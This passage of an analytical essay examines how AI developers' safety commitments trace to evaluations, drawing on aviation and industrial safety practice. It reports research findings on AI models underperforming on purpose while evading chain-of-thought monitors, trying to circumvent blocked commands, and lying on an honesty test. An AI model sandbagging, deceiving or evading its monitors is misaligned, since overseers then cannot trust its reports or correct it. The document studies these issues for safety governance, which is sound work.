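Tracing forward from the values will be harder. In one example in the new Spec, a user is comparing job offers, and the model may consider a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states that assumption and lets the user correct it. A grader can easily check whether the response states the assumption, but has to judge whether the model considered the right preferences. Graders agreed only moderately about detailed clauses, and they will probably agree less about "care". thezvi complains that many of the Spec's new examples have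 obvious answers, so the examples may not settle many hard cases. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the document, and Guo and Wolfe said in March that the tests would change along with it.

### Whether aviation's method can carry over

Zietsman argues that DO-178C-style tracing breaks down for AI systems, and quotes a report in which EASA, the European aviation regulator, calls the link from requirements to implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Zietsman points out that there is no low-level design between the requirement and the weights. This is probably a more serious difficulty than another he raises, that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The van's network gives the same answer to the same picture every time, yet P1 is no easier to trace.

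Zietsman's solution is to apply the aviation rules to the documents that govern a model, such as its standing instructions. The text of such a document is fixed, so its author can link every claim to a way of checking it, and every check to a claim. This seems right for the documents themselves, although Zietsman is also promoting a framework for doing it. Tests of individual Model Spec clauses already work this way. But developers can only give a document to a model or train the model on it, so even when every claim is traced, the model may behave badly in a situation that none of the checks covered.

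Nolte and colleagues think engineers exaggerate the difference between learned and conventional software. A driving program written entirely by hand would also meet situations its developers had not foreseen, so much of the difficulty comes from driving on open roads. For either kind of software, the remedy is to record what the design assumes about the road, watch for signs that the assumptions are wrong, and update the system when they are. On this view, P3 and P5 are ordinary safety requirements, and only matters such as the labelling and balance of the data are specific to AI.

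That is a good argument for keeping the upper part of the chain, from the safety goal to P1 and its assumptions. The argument is weaker for the step from P1 to the weights, where trials have to replace the design reviews and code tracing used elsewhere. Aviation's standard-setters seem to accept this. Zietsman reports that ED-324, an aviation standard for AI due in December 2026, replaces code tracing with data and model tracing, and exact behaviour with statistical limits.

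Statistical limits from trials are workable for a target like one failure in 1,000. Designers of large airliners, however, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and supporting that target by trials alone would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without such a failure. Interpretability research, which tries to determine what the parts of a network compute, might one day reduce the need for trials, but it would have to account for all the behaviour that matters to safety.

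Until then, engineers can rely less on the network by adding a simpler protection that they can trace in the usual way. If the van also had a radar brake that missed one pedestrian in 1,000, the two together would miss one in a million, provided they failed independently. But both could miss a child who steps out from behind a parked lorry, so their failures may not be independent. Developers of language models can add filters that check requests and responses, but many of those filters are trained models too.

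## From an AI developer's safety goal to thresholds and safeguards

The van's makers could at least write down how many pedestrians the network may miss. An AI developer might promise that its language model will not help anyone commit mass murder. It then has to decide how much help is too much, and how well its safeguards must work once a model can give that help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers, in 21 pages, every step from defining harm to checking individual safeguards.

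OpenAI published this second version in April 2025. By August 2026 the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model had reached one of them.

### From severe harm to a biological threshold

OpenAI's safety goal is to prevent "severe harm", by which it means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI explains that it wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size, but it gives no reason for its figures. It also doesn't specify how unlikely severe harm has to be, whereas the boiler's makers settled on a tolerable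 rate of one burst in 100,000 years of operation.

OpenAI tracks an ability closely if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: evaluations can closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: a plausible threat in the area would cause harm on the scale OpenAI has defined.
- *Net new*: nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
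- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

Three categories qualify: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI doesn't go through the five tests for biology, although a reader could probably supply most of the answers. It does explain some of its other choices. For example, it moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

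A model reaches the *High* biological threshold if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means that the assistance goes beyond what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The higher *Critical* threshold covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

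OpenAI associates the High threshold with the risk that non-state groups would become significantly more likely to carry out biological or chemical attacks, and would do so more often. This seems plausible, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many people such an attack would kill. An attack with a known agent might kill ten people, far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A backward trace from the threshold therefore needs another step showing that some of these attacks could kill thousands.

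### What happens above the threshold

OpenAI runs automated evaluations to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. For biology, they cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release, and include questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what it could do for somebody who got past its safeguards. Each automated evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the actual threshold. The framework doesn't list these scores, and OpenAI makes the final determination by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not by the scores alone.

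A High model needs security controls while OpenAI is developing it, and safeguards against misuse before release. To show that the safeguards are good enough, OpenAI must address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims:

| Claim | Example of a safeguard | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help | Train the model to refuse | Measure how often expert attackers succeed for a given effort |
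| Usage monitoring: OpenAI stops misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable | Scan requests and answers for signs of misuse | Measure how many harmful requests the monitors catch |
| Trust-based access: the people with access will not misuse it | Verify users' identities | Widen access in stages and watch for abuse |

Until version 2, OpenAI checked safeguards by rerunning its capability evaluations on the protected model. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. This is an improvement, since a model may refuse every question in a standard test and still answer when somebody disguises the request.

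In the full trace below, "argued" means OpenAI gives a reason why the step follows from the goal or the steps above it, and "asserted" means it states the step without giving one. "Judgment" means people decide case by case.

| Step | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | Prevent harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Asserted |
| Tracked category | Biology passes the five tests | Asserted |
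| High threshold | Meaningful help for a novice making a known threat | Asserted, with "meaningful" left to judgment |
| Associated risk | More likely and more frequent attacks by non-state groups | Asserted |
| Finding that a model is High | Automated scores plus all other evidence | Judgment |
| Required safeguards | Security and misuse protection at a "High standard" | Asserted |
| Claims | At least one claim covers every plausible known route to harm | Argued |
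| Efficacy checks | A measure and a pass mark for each safeguard | Judgment |
| Decision to release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Judgment |

The step marked "argued" is the closest in the chain to a refinement in van Lamsweerde's sense, because severe harm through misuse should not happen if the list of routes is complete and each claim is true. However, OpenAI never states how strong the evidence for a claim must be. Its table of requirements refers readers to an appendix for the High standard on misuse, but that appendix doesn't contain the standard, only examples that OpenAI warns are not a definitive list. The security appendix is firmer, because it lists practices that OpenAI "will require", such as multi-factor authentication and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure.

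*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, describes the new structure as more sensible than the old one but criticizes the parts on safeguards because they generally don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair for the misuse safeguards, because although OpenAI promises to set a pass mark for each safeguard, it can choose the mark after it has seen the model.

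People inside the company make all of these judgments. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, but only the board itself can reverse it.

### The same threshold at Anthropic and Google

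Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (published 17 April 2026) both include a threshold for much the same danger.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Novices with a basic relevant background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
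| What the help leads to | A known biological or chemical threat | Making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Compared with | Tools of 2021 | Not stated for this threshold | A world without generative AI |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
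| What is enough | Risk "sufficiently" minimized | A "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely | Residual risk at an "acceptable level" |

Google's threshold is the closest to a statement of risk because it refers to expected harm, which combines the likelihood of an attack with its severity. Google derives its thresholds by analyzing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one. This is a sensible way to work down from a goal, but the resulting thresholds are harder to test directly. An evaluator can check whether a model helps somebody grow a pathogen, but checking whether it adds expected harm at severe scale also requires estimating who would try and what they would do.

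Google therefore uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it before a model reaches the real threshold. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines the risk and plans a response. If it concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the real threshold, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This can be justified, for instance if a test turned out to be too easy. But the trace should record the old alert threshold and the reason for the change, because otherwise outsiders will see only that the model passed.

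Anthropic separates its commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following unilaterally. The "strong argument" standard is one of the recommendations. For its own models, Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now. It expects these protections to meet the recommended standard but doesn't guarantee it. This split dates from a rewrite in February 2026. As a result, a forward trace from Anthropic's threshold leads to both a recommendation and a commitment.

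All three companies may take other developers' models into account. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, one more such model may add little risk. OpenAI may then lower its requirements, but only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision that relies heavily on this reasoning. Even if each company is right that it adds only a little risk, the total could reach a level that nobody would have accepted.

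### Stated tolerances and paired indicators

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a stricter chain based on older industries. A developer would first set a *risk tolerance*, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Ideally, this would combine probability and severity over a period, for example by limiting the chance per year of a given amount of damage. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer could describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its probability. One of their examples is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

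The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurements. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks that get past them. Each has a threshold. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own. If the developer can't meet the control threshold, it must pause development.

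*Risk modelling* connects each pair to the tolerance. Analysts describe the steps that would lead to the harm and estimate the probability of each step with and without the model's help. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold then determine the third. Campos and colleagues expect the control threshold to be fixed in practice, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. The developer would then have to limit how capable its models become.

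Below is one such pair for biology. Every figure is invented for illustration.

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 0.001 extra mass-casualty attacks a year |
| Serious attempts by novices | 20 a year |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without the model | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that it succeeds with the model's full help | 1 in 500 |

Suppose experts judge that a model gives this much help once it scores 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That score is the risk threshold. Then:

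extra attacks without safeguards = 20 × (0.002 − 0.0001) = 0.038 a year

largest tolerable share of attempts that get past the safeguards = 0.001 ÷ 0.038 = 0.026

The control threshold is therefore about 1 attempt in 40. By the formula used for the van, testers could support that figure at 95% confidence if they made 119 independent attacks on the safeguards and all of them failed.

Suppose a stronger model scores 80% and raises the chance of success to 1 in 100. Without safeguards it would cause 0.198 extra attacks a year, so to stay within the tolerance, the safeguards could let through only about 1 attempt in 200. If the best available safeguards still let through 1 in 40, the risk would be about five times the tolerance, and the developer would have to wait.

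### The same division with weaker inputs

The boiler's makers did the same calculation when they derived the cut-off's required reliability from a tolerable rate of bursts. On IEC 61508's scale for rarely used functions, the invented figure of 0.026 would fall in SIL 1, the lowest grade.

The difference is how much anyone knows about the inputs. A maker can count how often burner controls stick, because there are many boilers and the controls fail fairly often. The number of people who will seriously try to make a biological weapon next year is much harder to estimate. If 2 people tried instead of 20, safeguards that let through one attempt in four would meet the tolerance. If 200 tried, the safeguards could let through only one in 380. Access to the model might also raise the number, by leading people to try who would otherwise have given up.

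Attackers also differ from valves in that they learn from one another. The 1 in 40 figure is an average over separate attempts, and it stops being useful if someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards, because almost every later attempt could then succeed. The developer would need another control indicator for how quickly it closes such a gap. OpenAI's appendix includes the time taken to fix a newly discovered attack among its possible checks.

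Campos and colleagues suggest getting the probabilities from a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The experts could, for instance, work out which hacking tasks a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then become the test, so a score on it would correspond to a change in risk.

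### Whether developers should state a tolerance

The developers justify capability thresholds by arguing that they can test what a model does, whereas nobody has good data on the probability of unprecedented harm. Google accepts that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will need. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents safety cases as something to build towards and expresses doubt that the company can easily match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, since new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

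Anthropic's early experience suggests that a precise requirement is not much use in a trace if nobody can measure it. Its first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold safety buffer to allow for further scaling of its models. A year later, the company admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the number with a request for informal estimates. The admission is still on the company's page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

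Thresholds can also prompt action without any estimate of probability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused those parts of its internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It could do this without knowing how many cyberattacks Astra would cause.

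Campos and colleagues reply that developers already set a risk tolerance implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and that most outsiders can't tell what it is. With the invented figures above, a developer that released the 60% model with safeguards that let through one attempt in ten would be accepting 0.0038 extra attacks a year, whether or not it did the calculation. Campos and colleagues also worry that without a fixed limit, risk could keep rising as models improve and safeguards become less adequate.

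This reply seems right, though it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the risk well. A developer can choose a tolerance without the data it needs to estimate the risk. It could state today how many deaths a year it is willing to risk, and report its estimate as a wide range. The public could then object to the tolerance. If each attack killed 5,000 people, the tolerance in the example would mean accepting an average of five deaths a year, which many people might find too high when stated that way.

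Measuring capability has also become less certain, which weakens the contrast the developers draw. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that confidently ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The more serious objection to numbers is that a developer could choose them to get the answer it wants. The required safeguards vary about a hundredfold across the plausible range for the number of attempts, so a company eager to release a model could pick the low end. This is a reason for somebody else to set the tolerance and check the inputs. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, and they cite aviation, where the FAA, not the manufacturers, sets the limit on catastrophic failures. Until regulators do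 the same for AI, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Campos and colleagues give only a fictional example of a complete pair. In the example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They concede in a footnote that current methods make such links hard to establish. Other researchers nevertheless use their scheme as a standard, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses it to grade developers' policies.

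Anthropic has moved towards reporting risk directly. Since February 2026, its policy has required Risk Reports, which it says "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Each report must analyze the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. The policy doesn't require numerical assessments or set a maximum acceptable level of risk. If a report put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, a reader could not tell from the policy whether Anthropic had broken it.

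OpenAI has moved towards structured arguments for safety. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 it had introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. They could answer this with a risk model that has a stated tolerance, provided that they also recorded the source of each probability.

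## Documenting how commitments link to evaluations

A developer that estimates risk has to record the source of each probability, and one that relies on thresholds has just as much to record. To check a single commitment, an outsider needs its wording and version, the threshold, the evaluation, the exact model tested, the result, the rule for interpreting it, the decision, and the name or role of whoever made the decision.

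### A record for one commitment

Engineers worked out most of these fields years ago. *Characterizing the Chain of Evidence for Software Safety Cases*, by Panesar-Walawege, Sabetzadeh and colleagues, describes what developers should keep to show that software meets IEC 61508. According to the paper, suppliers had almost no guidance on which evidence to collect, so they had to recover it after finishing the software, at great cost. The paper's model links each requirement to the hazard behind it, the part that must satisfy it and the documents that mention it. The model also includes version numbers for parts and documents, and the inputs, outputs, technique and responsible person or organization for each activity, such as a test. For the boiler, the entry for T1 would include who timed the valve and which version of the controller was running.

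The table below fills in a similar record for one test of OpenAI's High biological threshold, using OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Preparedness Framework, version 2: a High model needs safeguards before release |
| Threshold | Meaningful help for a novice making a known biological or chemical threat |
| Evaluation | 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, from the non-profit SecureBio |
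| Model tested | GPT-6 Astra, with no saved version of the weights identified |
| Result | 56%, or 63% if refusals count as correct answers |
| Rule for reading the result | Above 31%, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, is a sign of High |
| Decision | Treat Astra as High and apply the safeguards |
| Who decided | "We" for the level; for the safeguards, company leaders on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |

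This is a fairly good record. The rule for interpreting the result matters because a model may refuse questions it is able to answer correctly. On another of the four tests for this threshold, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% against a threshold of 80%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct. Astra therefore scored above the thresholds on three of the four tests with this adjustment and on two without it.

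OpenAI gives no rule for combining the four tests. It treated Astra as High as a precaution because three of the model's four scores were high. Later that month it also treated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, as High, although Sol's reported scores exceeded only two of the four thresholds. Both decisions are cautious, but an outsider can't tell which combination of scores would put a model below High.

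The record also needs to include the version of the evaluation. In September, OpenAI slightly updated an evaluation of whether models try to get around a blocked command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 5% of runs on the old version and 7.3% on the new one. A reader who didn't know the versions differed could easily mistake that difference for a change in the model.

Scope, meaning which models a commitment covers, is another field that is easy to forget. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Model Republic responds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for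 models that act on a user's behalf. If xAI had meant to exempt coding models, it could have stated the exemption alongside the 50% limit.

### What SB 53 and the EU Code require

Large developers already have to document some of this. SB 53 requires a public transparency report with each new frontier model, and the EU Code requires a model report for the AI Office.

| Field | SB 53 transparency report | EU Code model report |
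|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Not specified | Why the risks are acceptable, including safety margins |
| Evaluation | Summary of the risk assessments | How the developer ran and scored each test, with sample inputs and outputs |
| Model tested | The model and its release date | Description of the model and its versions |
| Result | Summary | Detailed results |
| Rule for reading the result | Not specified | Comparison with human scores, where there are any |
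| Decision | Other steps taken to fulfil the framework | Reasons for going ahead, and conditions that would undermine them |
| Who decided | Only the role of outside evaluators | How the developer decided, including any outside input |

The EU record is much fuller, but the public may see only a summary of it. A Californian who wants to know why a company thought a model was safe enough has to rely on the less complete document.

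STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, goes into more detail about individual tests. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test relates to, how they graded the answers, which version of the model they tested and with which safeguards, and how human experts performed. They also state what result would have changed their conclusion, which is probably the most useful item because it is hard to make up a convincing answer after seeing the score.

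*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, describes documentation as necessary to a working safety process but not "a talisman" that shows the process is working. Even a complete record may not justify the safeguards it lists. The table for Astra shows that the virology test belongs to the High threshold and that OpenAI applied safeguards, but not why those safeguards are enough.

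### Recording the reasoning

Developers can record that reasoning in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot do X". Evidence is material such as test results. An argument is the explanation of why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support the claim.

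Engineers often draw safety cases in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). Claims are rectangles called "goals", arguments are parallelograms called "strategies", and pieces of evidence are circles called "solutions". A GSN goal can be any claim in the case, not just a safety goal. Other symbols show context and assumptions. Below is a small case in text form, assembled from what OpenAI reports about Astra's biological safeguards. OpenAI did not write it in this form.

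```
GOAL 1: Novices cannot get enough help from Astra to make
        a known biological threat
   Context: release to ordinary users, with all safeguards on
   Assumption: a novice would need many tailored answers,
               so one leaked answer is not enough

   STRATEGY: argue over each layer a dangerous request must pass

      GOAL 2: The model itself refuses dangerous requests
         Solution: 99.8% safe responses to severe test prompts

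      GOAL 3: Monitors block dangerous answers it gives anyway
         Solution: results of the monitor tests

      GOAL 4: Attackers cannot reliably defeat both layers
         Solution: attacks by four outside organizations
```

The assumption is OpenAI's own hypothesis. If a novice needed only one good answer, Goal 1 could be false even if every solution in the diagram were accurate.

A safety case should also include evidence against its claims. SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards using its own prompts, and the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. This doesn't refute Goal 2, since the prompts were different and the answers Astra gave may vary a lot in how dangerous they are. But the gap between 82.9% and 99.8% needs an explanation, which in GSN would belong under Goal 2. OpenAI may explain the gap in its internal safeguards report,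 but the system card contains only a public summary of that report.

Lee and colleagues find that earlier work on AI safety cases mostly covers isolated examples or single elements, without an overall account of how claims, arguments and evidence fit together. They add that teams use the same words differently, so one team's "robustness claim" may not mean the same as another's. They propose standard templates, and software to update the links between risks, controls and results after each round of tests. They studied published papers, so developers' private safety cases could be better or worse.

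### Do AI safety cases follow established practice?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. Among other things, they criticize the notation in a published template, which places evidence directly beneath the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument between them. The equivalent in the example above would be to attach the attack results to Goal 1 and leave out everything else.

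Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases. Most of these cases justify releasing a model that the developer has already trained, on the grounds that tests found nothing bad enough to stop the release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because the test aircraft didn't crash. They want developers to start the case before training, when they can still change things like the training data, and to maintain it until they retire the model. They add that AI researchers usually justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, which is a weak argument if the researchers don't also adopt those industries' methods.

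Lee and colleagues focus more on how AI differs. Traditional safety cases assume a precise specification and known ways of failing, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Some AI systems also depend on another company's model, which can change without notice.

I don't think these positions conflict as much as they seem to.

Nobody can write in advance the argument about an ability they did not foresee, but a developer can record why it chose its training data and what it plans to do if a dangerous ability appears. The criticism is most persuasive for decisions like these, which the developer controls.

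Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects on different grounds, arguing that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod's safety case shows why Greenblatt might still worry, since its writers started out believing that the aircraft was safe.

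OpenAI's plan for safety cases before training would address part of the complaint about timing. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts the plan would be enough but thinks fully implementing it would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice.

### The tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's commitments are harder to trace because it has two frameworks, the older of which is the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). This is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For three of these, OpenAI describes three tiers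 of increasingly dangerous ability.

In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards assigned the model a tier. The group had made a separate complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February (Fortune, 2026).

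For Astra, the trace looks like this:

| Category | Tiers in the framework | What the system card contains | Tier a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework | Tier 3 |
| CBRN | Three | "High" for biological and chemical threats | Tier 2 |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Many test results, but no overall level | Unclear |
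| Harmful manipulation | None | No section on it | None exists |

OpenAI defines tier 3 for cyber offense in almost the same words as Critical, and tier 2 for CBRN in almost the same words as High, so adding one line to the system card would complete both links.

Astra's tier for loss of control is harder to determine. A tier 2 model performs about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection "across a variety of evaluation methods". These include monitoring of its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught less than 11% of cases on one test, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. In a separate test of sabotage, however,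 Astra almost never evaded a specialized monitor that could also see its actions. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether Astra belongs in tier 1 or tier 2.

The Preparedness Framework covers one part of this category, AI self-improvement, and has no level for the rest. OpenAI judged Astra to be below the High level for AI self-improvement.

### What OpenAI promised to publish

Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on the wording of its new framework. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk. It documents the results in a model report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report, and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting. The section on model reporting contains no promise to publish the tiers.

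Forlini says the framework assigns a tier in all four categories, with different mitigations for each tier. But the framework's text has no tiers for harmful manipulation and doesn't list mitigations by tier. The complaint is weak if it is only that OpenAI promised to publish a tier for each category and didn't.

A broader version of the complaint is stronger. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the assessments they carried out under their frameworks, along with the results. OpenAI writes in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, yet the Astra system card contains no such estimate. The closest it comes to a conclusion is a remark that the alignment results "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". A reader can't tell from this how likely OpenAI thinks the harm is, or how much risk it was willing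 to accept.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. This explains the levels in the system cards but doesn't address the point about loss of control, because, as the Midas Project notes, the Preparedness Framework has no such category.

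On 22 September, eight days after Fortune published the complaint, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra system card. The new appendix again gives Preparedness levels but no tiers. If California's Attorney General took up the case, the outcome could depend largely on whether the alignment results count as a summary of the loss-of-control assessment. Unlike the public, the AI Office can ask OpenAI for the tiers directly.

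### Results with no commitment above them

A backward trace through the same system card shows the opposite gap, in which some evaluations are not linked to any stated commitment. Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, 4.2 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measures how well a model helps clinicians, but OpenAI states no minimum score and no decision that depended on the result. OpenAI also reports how often Astra makes factual errors in conversations that users had flagged, without stating an acceptable rate.

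A quick way to find such results is to ask what score would have changed the decision. OpenAI gives 31% for the virology test, at least as one sign among several, but the system card gives no such score for HealthBench.

Some tests that seem to have no parent requirement have one outside the safety frameworks. For example, OpenAI's tests of how Astra treats users under 18 trace to age-specific policies, which trace to the Model Spec.

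Unlike the boiler's R4, an evaluation without a commitment does no harm by itself. Doctors may well want to know the HealthBench score, and OpenAI would be wrong to delete it just to tidy the trace. But readers may mistake a long system card for a complete one. Astra's has more than 90 figures, and a reader could look at all of them without noticing that loss of control has no tier. Labeling each result with the commitment it serves, or as "for information", would make such omissions much easier to spot.

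The monitoring results fall in between. Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its behavior than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and OpenAI writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. OpenAI hasn't stated that limit, but once it does, the same measurements could show whether the next model is within it.

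## Vague goals and ambiguous clauses

The trace obviously breaks where OpenAI sets no limit on how far monitoring may degrade, but a break is harder to notice in a sentence that looks like a complete requirement. The table below shows five examples from developers' frameworks. The Google and Anthropic wording comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

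| Fault | Example | What an outsider cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined term | Google ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" | How much harm is severe |
| Discretionary verb | Google lists safeguards that it "may include" | Whether leaving one out breaks the commitment |
| Comparison with competitors | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival lacks them | How low they could go |
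| Safeguards left for later | OpenAI doesn't specify safeguards for Critical models | Whether they would be enough |
| Two readings | OpenAI requires protection against misaligned models that are High in cybersecurity | Whether this covers models that can't work alone for long |

A program that looks for missing links would not flag these sentences, because a vague requirement can still have a goal above it and a test below it. The vagueness becomes a problem when somebody compares the requirement with the test result, because no result can contradict the claim that a risk is "acceptable" if nobody has said what would be unacceptable.

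### How engineers tighten a requirement

Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the main international standard on writing requirements, each requirement should have only one possible interpretation, contain a single demand, be achievable, and be verifiable, which means that somebody can check whether the system meets it. The standard uses "shall" for binding requirements and warns against loopholes such as "if possible" and "as appropriate", comparisons such as "better than", and vague adjectives such as "significant".

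Engineers can avoid many of these faults by using fixed sentence patterns. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published the best-known set in 2009 as the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS). Most of the boiler's requirements fit its patterns easily:

| Used for | Pattern | Boiler example |
|---|---|---|
| Things that always hold | The [system] shall [response] | The controller shall log every cut-off |
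| Events | When [trigger], the [system] shall [response] | When the pressure reaches 8 bar, the controller shall shut the fuel valves within 2 seconds |
| States | While [state], the [system] shall [response] | While nobody has reset the cut-off by hand, the controller shall keep the valves shut |
| Faults | If [trigger], then the [system] shall [response] | If the sensors disagree by more than 0.5 bar, then the controller shall shut the valves |
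| Optional parts | Where [feature is present], the [system] shall [response] | Where the boiler has an alarm, the controller shall sound it at 7.5 bar |

The patterns require the writer to name who or what must act and to put any condition in the same sentence as the action, but they still allow vague conditions such as "when the risk is significant".

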